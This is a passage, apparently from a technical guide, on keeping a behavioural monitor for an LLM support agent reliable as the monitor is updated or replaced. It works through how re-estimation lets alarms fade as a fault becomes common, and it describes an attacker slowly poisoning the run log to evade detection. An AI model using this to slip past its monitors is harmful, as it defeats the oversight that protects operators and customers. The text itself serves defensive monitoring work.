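Updating the model without approval takes much less work, because nobody has to judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable. Koohestani and colleagues add each new run to the transition counts of their TriCEGAR model and recalculate the probabilities. They also periodically rebuild the decision tree that defines the states, to include newer traces. With continuous re-estimation, the model follows a change in frequencies within days. Rebuilding the tree is slower but can also add new distinctions between states.

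Suppose the support agent, which handles 10,000 runs a month, begins to skip the summary in some of them. The share of affected runs is 0.1 per cent in month 1 and doubles every month. A step raises an alarm if its surprise exceeds 7 bits. One model keeps the probabilities from month 1, while the other is re-estimated every month from the previous month's runs.

| Month | Runs that skip the summary | Alarms with the fixed model | Surprise in the updated model (bits) | Alarms with the updated model |
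|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 9.97 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 8.97 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 7.97 | 80 |
| 5 | 160 | 160 | 6.97 | 0 |
| 6 | 320 | 320 | 5.97 | 0 |

The alarms stop just as the fault becomes common, because the updated model treats the fault as normal behaviour. Without a filter for rare transitions, an alarm for a missing step would stop after the first rebuild.

Updating the alarm limit can have the same effect even if the model stays fixed. If the team resets the limit every month so that 1 per cent of recent runs exceed it, about 1 per cent of runs will cause alarms however badly the agent behaves.

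An attacker can exploit this by introducing a harmful pattern slowly. Dang warns that an attacker could contaminate the log this way before the first model is built, and every automatic rebuild gives the attacker another chance. Requiring approval for rebuilds makes this harder, although a reviewer may still approve an attack by mistake.

Automatic updates are safer if the team keeps a fixed model that someone has reviewed and compares every update with it. If the team compares each update only with the previous one, it might miss a large change that builds up in small steps.

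### Replacing the model

The reference model needs a version number tied to the version of the system it describes. The record for each version should include the language model, the prompt, the list of tools, the abstraction, the alarm limit, the training runs and any approvals. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved prompt and checking it at every call. If the prompt has changed, the agent stops until someone reviews the change. A hash of the prompt can't detect an unannounced update by the provider, so the team should also run the fixed set of requests regularly.

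When the language model changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and build a new one before the agent resumes work. This is the cautious choice for an agent that can make payments. For a less dangerous agent, the team can learn a new behavioural model from test runs and then test it alongside the old one on live runs. During this trial, the monitor acts only on the old model's alarms and records the new model's. The old model may raise many false alarms on the changed agent, so it makes sense to pause only steps that could do harm and log the rest.

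| Old model | New model | What the team should check |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | alarm | whether the run is harmful, as with any alarm |
| alarm | no alarm | whether the planned change explains the run, or the new model has absorbed a fault |
| no alarm | alarm | whether the new log lacks legitimate behaviour, or the agent is ignoring a new rule |
| no alarm | no alarm | whether both models miss known attacks |

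The second row needs the most attention because its alarms will disappear when the new model replaces the old one. With last-event automata, the team can also list every transition that the new model adds or removes. If the only planned change was to add a translation tool, the team would expect new transitions to and from translate, but not a new transition from read to send.

The trial must use runs that were not used to learn the new model. As when setting the limit, it takes 299 acceptable runs, all without an alarm in this case, to support a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The trial should also last long enough to include weekly or monthly tasks, and the team should replay stored attacks through both models. The team can then switch to the new model, but should keep the old one in case it has to restore the earlier version of the agent.

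Keeping old runs in the training log can make the model worse, even though more data usually helps, because a model learned from the combined log allows everything that either version of the system did. Suppose 600 of 1,000 old runs skipped the search. The prompt is then changed to require a search, and the team adds 100 new runs, all of which include one. The combined model still gives skipping the search a probability of 55 per cent (600 out of 1,100), so it treats breaking the new rule as more normal than following it.

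The team can remove old runs from the training log once these conditions hold:

- The old version is out of service, and its model and limit are stored in case it returns.
- The new log is large enough that few runs contain a transition found in no other run.
- Someone has checked the old log for rare legitimate tasks, such as yearly refunds, and has copied those that are still valid or reproduced them with the new version.
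- The new model has passed the trial and detects the stored attacks at least as well as the old one.

Runs removed from the training log are still worth keeping, because an investigator may need them months later to find out when a fault began. Narayanan and Nagaraj, who write about banks, recommend a tamper-evident log and give seven years as a typical retention period. If the runs contain customers' data, the team also has to follow the rules on how long it may keep them.
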